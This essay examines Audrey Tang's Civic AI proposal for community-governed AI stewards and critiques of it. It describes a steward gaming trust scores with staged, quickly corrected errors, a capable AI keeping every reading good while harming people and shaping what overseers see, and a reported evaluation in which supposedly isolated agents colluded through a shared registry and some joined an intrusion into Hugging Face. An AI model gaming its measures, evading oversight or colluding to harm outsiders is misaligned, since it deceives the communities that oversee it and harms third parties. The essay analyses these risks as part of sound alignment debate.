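Each community sets its own passing score. Some measures rely on answers from affected people, others on audits or rehearsed handovers. In a March 2026 speech in Oxford, Tang called for citizen-led evaluations and described the six principles as a minimum that any AI system should meet before it serves a democratic community. A Kami that falls short can lose its resources, its permissions or its post.

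### What exists so far

The best-documented Kami is jdd-kami, which Tang runs with Tenzin Yangtso, a collaborator. During a flight, Tang ran it on a small computer with no internet connection and asked it to write about democracy. In an interview with MIT Solve, Tang describes giving it an idea in the middle of the night and having it write the code before morning. These examples show that a local agent can be useful to the people who look after it, but not that a larger community can govern one.

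In the week of the Oxford speech, jdd-kami also ran two sessions on Habermolt, a platform where people teach AI agents their views and the agents then deliberate. Hundreds of agents took part, and 85 per cent favoured aligning AI through democratic processes rather than to fixed values. The people behind those agents contributed opinions to a discussion that the Kami ran, but they weren't a community deciding whether to keep it as their steward.

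Tang uses the word more loosely for software that detects child sexual abuse material, which platforms such as Discord or Roblox can train through ROOST, an open-source safety initiative. The software adapts to local conditions, but a company runs it and the company's users can't remove it.

Civic AI's home page lists four "proof points", none of which describes a community running a Kami. One is Taiwan's deliberation on scam advertisements, in which 447 citizens met in 44 online rooms while software transcribed and summarised their discussions. This isn't evidence about Kami, because no agent held a role that the citizens could take away, though it may be good evidence for citizen deliberation. The others are an essay on the technical case for small systems, work on civic participation, and a project in which people involved in long-term care helped to define responsible AI. Tang and Green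 present Civic AI as an invitation, not a finished framework. Nobody has yet tested whether a community would notice that its steward was failing, or would switch off a steward it had come to find convenient.

### Gaming the measure

Tang has argued that an agent could game relational health only by becoming better aligned with people, because the participants measure it themselves, quickly and in detail. This is true of some tricks, such as faking a completed handover, which is hard to do in front of the people who have to take over.

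Trust-under-loss is easier to game. If a steward wrongly rejects 20 applications for flood relief and handles the appeals so badly that only five of the applicants trust it more afterwards, its score is 25 per cent. If it also misspells 80 other people's names, corrects each mistake within a minute, and 72 of them trust it more as a result, its score rises to 77 per cent, although the rejected applicants are no better off. Another measure proposed on the website counts harms that recur within 90 days, which might expose the trick if misspelt names count as harms.

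OpenAI also had direct and rapid feedback when GPT-4o began to flatter its users. Tang's claim holds only if participants can see everything that matters, including what happened to people who gave up and left, and the agent cannot change how participants judge it.

Requiring stewards to reach a threshold, rather than maximise their score, reduces the incentive to cheat. If the threshold is 60 per cent, a steward at 77 gains nothing from further tricks, but one at 55 has as much to gain as before. An agent that didn't mind being shut down would have no motive to cheat, but its operator might. Communities that copy the highest-scoring stewards would also spread whatever tricks had produced those scores.

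### The cheapest possible garden

The most probing criticism of the proposal comes from an AI safety researcher who goes by plex. *Conversation with plex* (Tang and plex, 2025) discusses what would happen if many such agents coexisted and some became far more capable than people.

Their example comes from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superhuman Minds run spaceships full of people. plex imagines that the Minds compete for power and that a rule requires each to carry 100,000 conscious humans. Each Mind would look after them using as few resources as it could. Tang compares this to using plastic plants to satisfy a rule that every good citizen must have a garden.

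plex argued that the other Minds could see the plastic but no common system would punish it, so better inspection wouldn't solve this problem. If a real garden costs 10 a year and a plastic one costs 1, the sanction has to take away more than 9 a year, and somebody has to be willing and able to impose it.

Tang agreed, and proposed starting with communities that can defend themselves, then having the larger players enforce the same norm on everyone else. Together, the enforcers would have to be stronger than any agent that refused, and they would have to accept the losses a confrontation would bring. Tang and plex disagreed about how many large players would be enough. plex also thought that agents would break the norm little by little, and that hiding how far they had gone would take much less effort than detecting it.

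### Good readings and bad conditions

Tang's answer to gradual decline was to make people's preferences visible through local and regional dashboards, with measures such as polarisation per minute. plex thought these might keep a society safe up to a considerably higher level of AI capability, though this might add little time if capability was growing exponentially. Eventually an AI could keep every reading good while harming people in ways nobody had thought to measure.

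plex argued that people would need to have solved moral philosophy to come up with measures that survived such an AI. Tang replied that this is much easier for one small community than for the whole world. A village can agree on how to share a well without a theory of justice. plex found that plausible but worried that local solutions might add up to something bad, since each could look healthy while the whole declined.

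Tang proposes settling each conflict one level above the people who have it, and never at the very top. Because everyone belongs to several communities, a nurse who is also a parent and a tenant can carry information between a hospital, a school and a housing association. This works for harms that someone experiences in at least one of these roles, but not for dangers too slow or spread out for anyone to notice locally.

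### Competition against agents that care

Even a well-measured steward may lose to competitors that spend less on people. Suppose two agents start with equal resources. The first reinvests all its gains and grows by 10 per cent a round, while the second spends a tenth of its gains on its community and grows by 9 per cent. After 100 rounds the first is about 2.5 times as large as the second, and after 500 about 96 times. The second grows faster, however, if its community returns more than it receives, for example by sending the agent more business.

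Tang expects something like this, and hopes that once everyone knows that limited, steerable systems can earn better returns, investors will treat unlimited ones as irresponsible. Tang compared unlimited systems to Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer. plex, who believes that companies will earn more the fewer limits they put on their AI, pointed out that manufacturers had reasonably good substitutes for Freon. Tang answered that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out Freon, forced companies to develop the alternatives by setting a deadline before they were viable at scale.

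That is a better argument for regulation than for higher returns, because the treaty didn't depend on safe refrigerants already being more profitable. But an AI treaty would need inspectors who could tell whether a system had stayed within its limits. plex also knew of no technology of comparable economic and strategic importance that the world had held back.

In the discussion of the DeepMind talk, another commenter objected that any AI that ignored its limits would have a huge advantage. Tang agreed that this is true when attack is easier than defence, and wants to change the technology so that defence is easier. Limited, cooperative agents could then survive an attack by a more ambitious one. Defence would have to be easier against all three of persuasion, computer intrusion and physical attack, because an aggressor needs only one of them to work.

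### Whether the limits last

plex's deeper objection was that "Boundedness is an unstable property." A moderately powerful system with some control over its own development would tend to increase its influence, and a system that helps to build its successor might leave out something that had made it safe. A cap that people enforce from outside doesn't depend on the agent's character. But people have to want to keep it, and plex thought a sufficiently capable AI could choose what they see and hear so that they ended up asking for what it preferred.

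Tang proposes moving one step at a time. People would first get control of existing systems, such as the algorithms that choose what appears on social media, then use the coordination they had gained to decide on the next step. If they could not take that step safely, they would stop. plex called this healthy but very ambitious. The plan requires people to recognise the danger in time and give up the benefits of continuing.

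plex and Tang ended closer to agreement than they began. plex still expects powerful AI to require a theory of alignment that works at any level of capability, but endorsed Tang's work on coordination as among the most useful approaches. Their disagreement matters less for a flood-relief bot running on a laptop, because its owner can shut it down.

### Agents that join in judging

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, would give agents a more active role in a community. A Kami has its own conduct judged by the community, whereas the agents Hadfield describes also predict how the community would judge other people and help enforce those judgements.

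A paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute that builds on Hadfield's account defines normative competence as the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour prompted them, and adjust. Communities keep order largely because ordinary members punish offenders, for example by criticising them or refusing to trade with them. For this to work, members have to punish the same behaviour, so they rely on a shared source of judgements, which may be custom, a council of elders or a court.

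Agents that ignored these judgements could weaken their effect without doing anything wrong. Suppose a supplier can gain 100 by cheating but would lose business worth 150 if every customer then avoided it. If AI agents that consider only price make half the purchases, the loss falls to 75 and cheating becomes profitable. The paper therefore proposes that agents also refuse to deal with offenders.

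Joining a boycott can also be wrong. In an example from the paper, an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer receives a message from a local official urging it to drop one of them. The official may allege unfair labour practices, or may be angry that the supplier opposed the official's re-election. An agent that joined every boycott would help the official take revenge in the second case, so a competent agent would have to predict which complaint the community's legitimate institutions would uphold.

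Current models may not be ready for this, since the small models in an experiment on group contributions tended to punish the most generous members. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) describes two relevant experiments, both presented as work in progress. The first tests whether a language-model agent that joins an established group finds the group's rules better if it is told to watch what others punish. Some of these are "silly rules" that don't directly affect anyone's welfare, so the agent can't guess them from common sense. In the second, agents that learn by trial and error get an authority that they all know the others consult.

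Predicting punishment also gives an agent no reason to behave well when nobody is watching. The Knight paper appeals to Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, an imagined observer whose blame a moral person tries not to deserve, even if nobody would voice it. The paper calls for agents to have this motive as well as the ability to predict punishment, but the ability is much easier to test.

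### Organic alignment

Softmax, the company of Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear, hopes to produce that motive through training. It uses the term "organic alignment" for how individuals learn to form larger wholes, as cells form organisms and people form societies. An agent would learn alongside others in social environments and ideally come to see itself as part of human civilisation and care about it.

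In *Red Button, Blue Button*, Agarwal (2026) explains why Softmax thinks current training is insufficient. In a popular online poll, everyone presses a red or a blue button. People who press red always survive, while people who press blue survive only if more than half press blue. Models that answered quickly often chose blue, while those that reasoned at length more often chose red, though Agarwal warns that small changes in wording altered the answers. Softmax's remedy is to train agents where bargaining, reputation and broken trust have real consequences, so that they become "constrained by their reputation and role" among other agents.

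This relies on relational stakes more than the Kami proposal does, and Softmax acknowledges that cooperation can go wrong, since living things get cancer and human societies have practised slavery. *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup focused on organic alignment* quotes Shear as saying that an AI that tries to take over everything is like a cancer, and that a society of agents would need an immune system to stop it. The post's writer replied that such a defence gives false security if attack is much easier than defence. Tang's proposal also depends on this not being the case. A commenter on *Alignment first, intelligence later* warned that agents that care about a larger whole may come to see humans as its parasites.

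Softmax's *Essays and research* page lists essays and surveys through October 2026, but no paper that reports experimental results. The company has given a technical talk on evolving cooperation and now offers online leagues in which people and their coding agents play multiplayer games. The leagues could become a good place to test the idea, but success in a league wouldn't show that an agent cares about anyone outside it.

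### How long social training lasts

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports the closest published results. In its model, an agent sometimes has to choose between completing a task and respecting a rule. The agent counts how often its surroundings have rewarded each choice and makes the two choices in about the same proportion. When people supply the rewards, the agent gradually learns their trade-offs, a process Brennan and colleagues call socialisation. Later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo it.

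A simplified version shows how quickly. Suppose a community has always rewarded respect for the rule, and the agent then goes through training that always rewards the task:

| What the agent remembers | Rule-breaking after 10 task-only cases | Task-only cases until it breaks the rule half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases with the community, and everything since | 9% | 100 |
| 1,000 cases with the community, and everything since | 1% | 1,000 |
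| Only the latest 50 cases | 20% | 25 |

Longer experience with the community gives more protection, but an agent that forgets loses that protection quickly, however long the experience was. Violations also begin well before the agent's usual behaviour changes. A complete prohibition avoids this because later experience can't weaken it, but it also prevents the agent from learning that the rule was mistaken. For a Kami, this favours setting fixed limits on the few actions a community could never reverse and letting the agent learn how to handle the rest.

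Brennan and colleagues' experiments with small neural networks suggest that the training target and the memory both matter, but they don't show that deployed language models work the same way. The model also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn anything good, because an environment that rewards bad conduct socialises an agent just as effectively.

### When loyalty harms the neighbours

Suppose two towns lie on the same river, each with its own Kami. The upstream Kami recommends a flood barrier that saves its town 4 million euros and causes 7 million euros of damage downstream. Tang says a Kami should be accountable only to its own community, and the upstream residents have good reason to be satisfied. The representation gap covers all groups that a decision materially affects, which should include the people downstream, but the upstream town sets the threshold.

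Tang would resolve such conflicts through federation, in which the agents agree on common rules, and subsidiarity, in which people settle each problem at the most local level that can solve it. Under subsidiarity, a regional body would decide on the barrier, but it needs the power to overrule the upstream town, or the town can build anyway. Tang wants larger systems to convene the parties only temporarily, with no permanent authority above them all. Courts and legislatures can already overrule the parties within a country, but nobody can do so between countries or among agents too powerful for any government to restrain.

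A commenter on Tang's talk imagined a community whose AI has persuaded every member to value cruelty, and so gets excellent ratings from them. If other communities' agents may intervene whenever they find this AI's values intolerable, it could claim the same right against them. The Knight paper's framework suggests how a wider order can set limits on what a community may do. The US constitution, for example, lets a religious group shun members who dress immodestly, but not abuse children. This works only if both sides accept the institution that sets the limits, or are too weak to defy it.

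Agents can also form a community of their own. Brennan and colleagues describe a summer 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated, found a shared software registry and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Some helped others with no benefit to themselves. About 700 then took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has established how the agents acquired this behaviour, but it shows that members of a group can cooperate generously with each other while seriously harming outsiders.

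### Majorities and minorities

A steward can also favour most of its community over the rest. With an approval threshold of 80 per cent, a Kami passes if 90 of 100 residents approve of it, even if the ten who object all belong to one minority. Tang proposes bridging methods like those of Community Notes, with a larger bonus for reaching small and distinct groups. This Kami would fail a bridge index that required support from both the majority and the minority.

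Bridging protects a minority better against new harms than against existing ones. Disagreement among raters on X only prevents a Community Note from appearing, but if a town disagrees about its steward's plan to repair a neglected district, the district stays neglected. A majority that benefits from the existing arrangement can therefore keep it by withholding agreement.

Civic AI also emphasises people's freedom to leave and take their data with them. This helps someone who can choose another housing association, but not a family with only one school within reach. Tang, following Tronto, accepts that care works as a political ideal only where democratic institutions already guarantee rights and justice. A minority without those guarantees gains little from a steward that the majority can inspect, correct and switch off.
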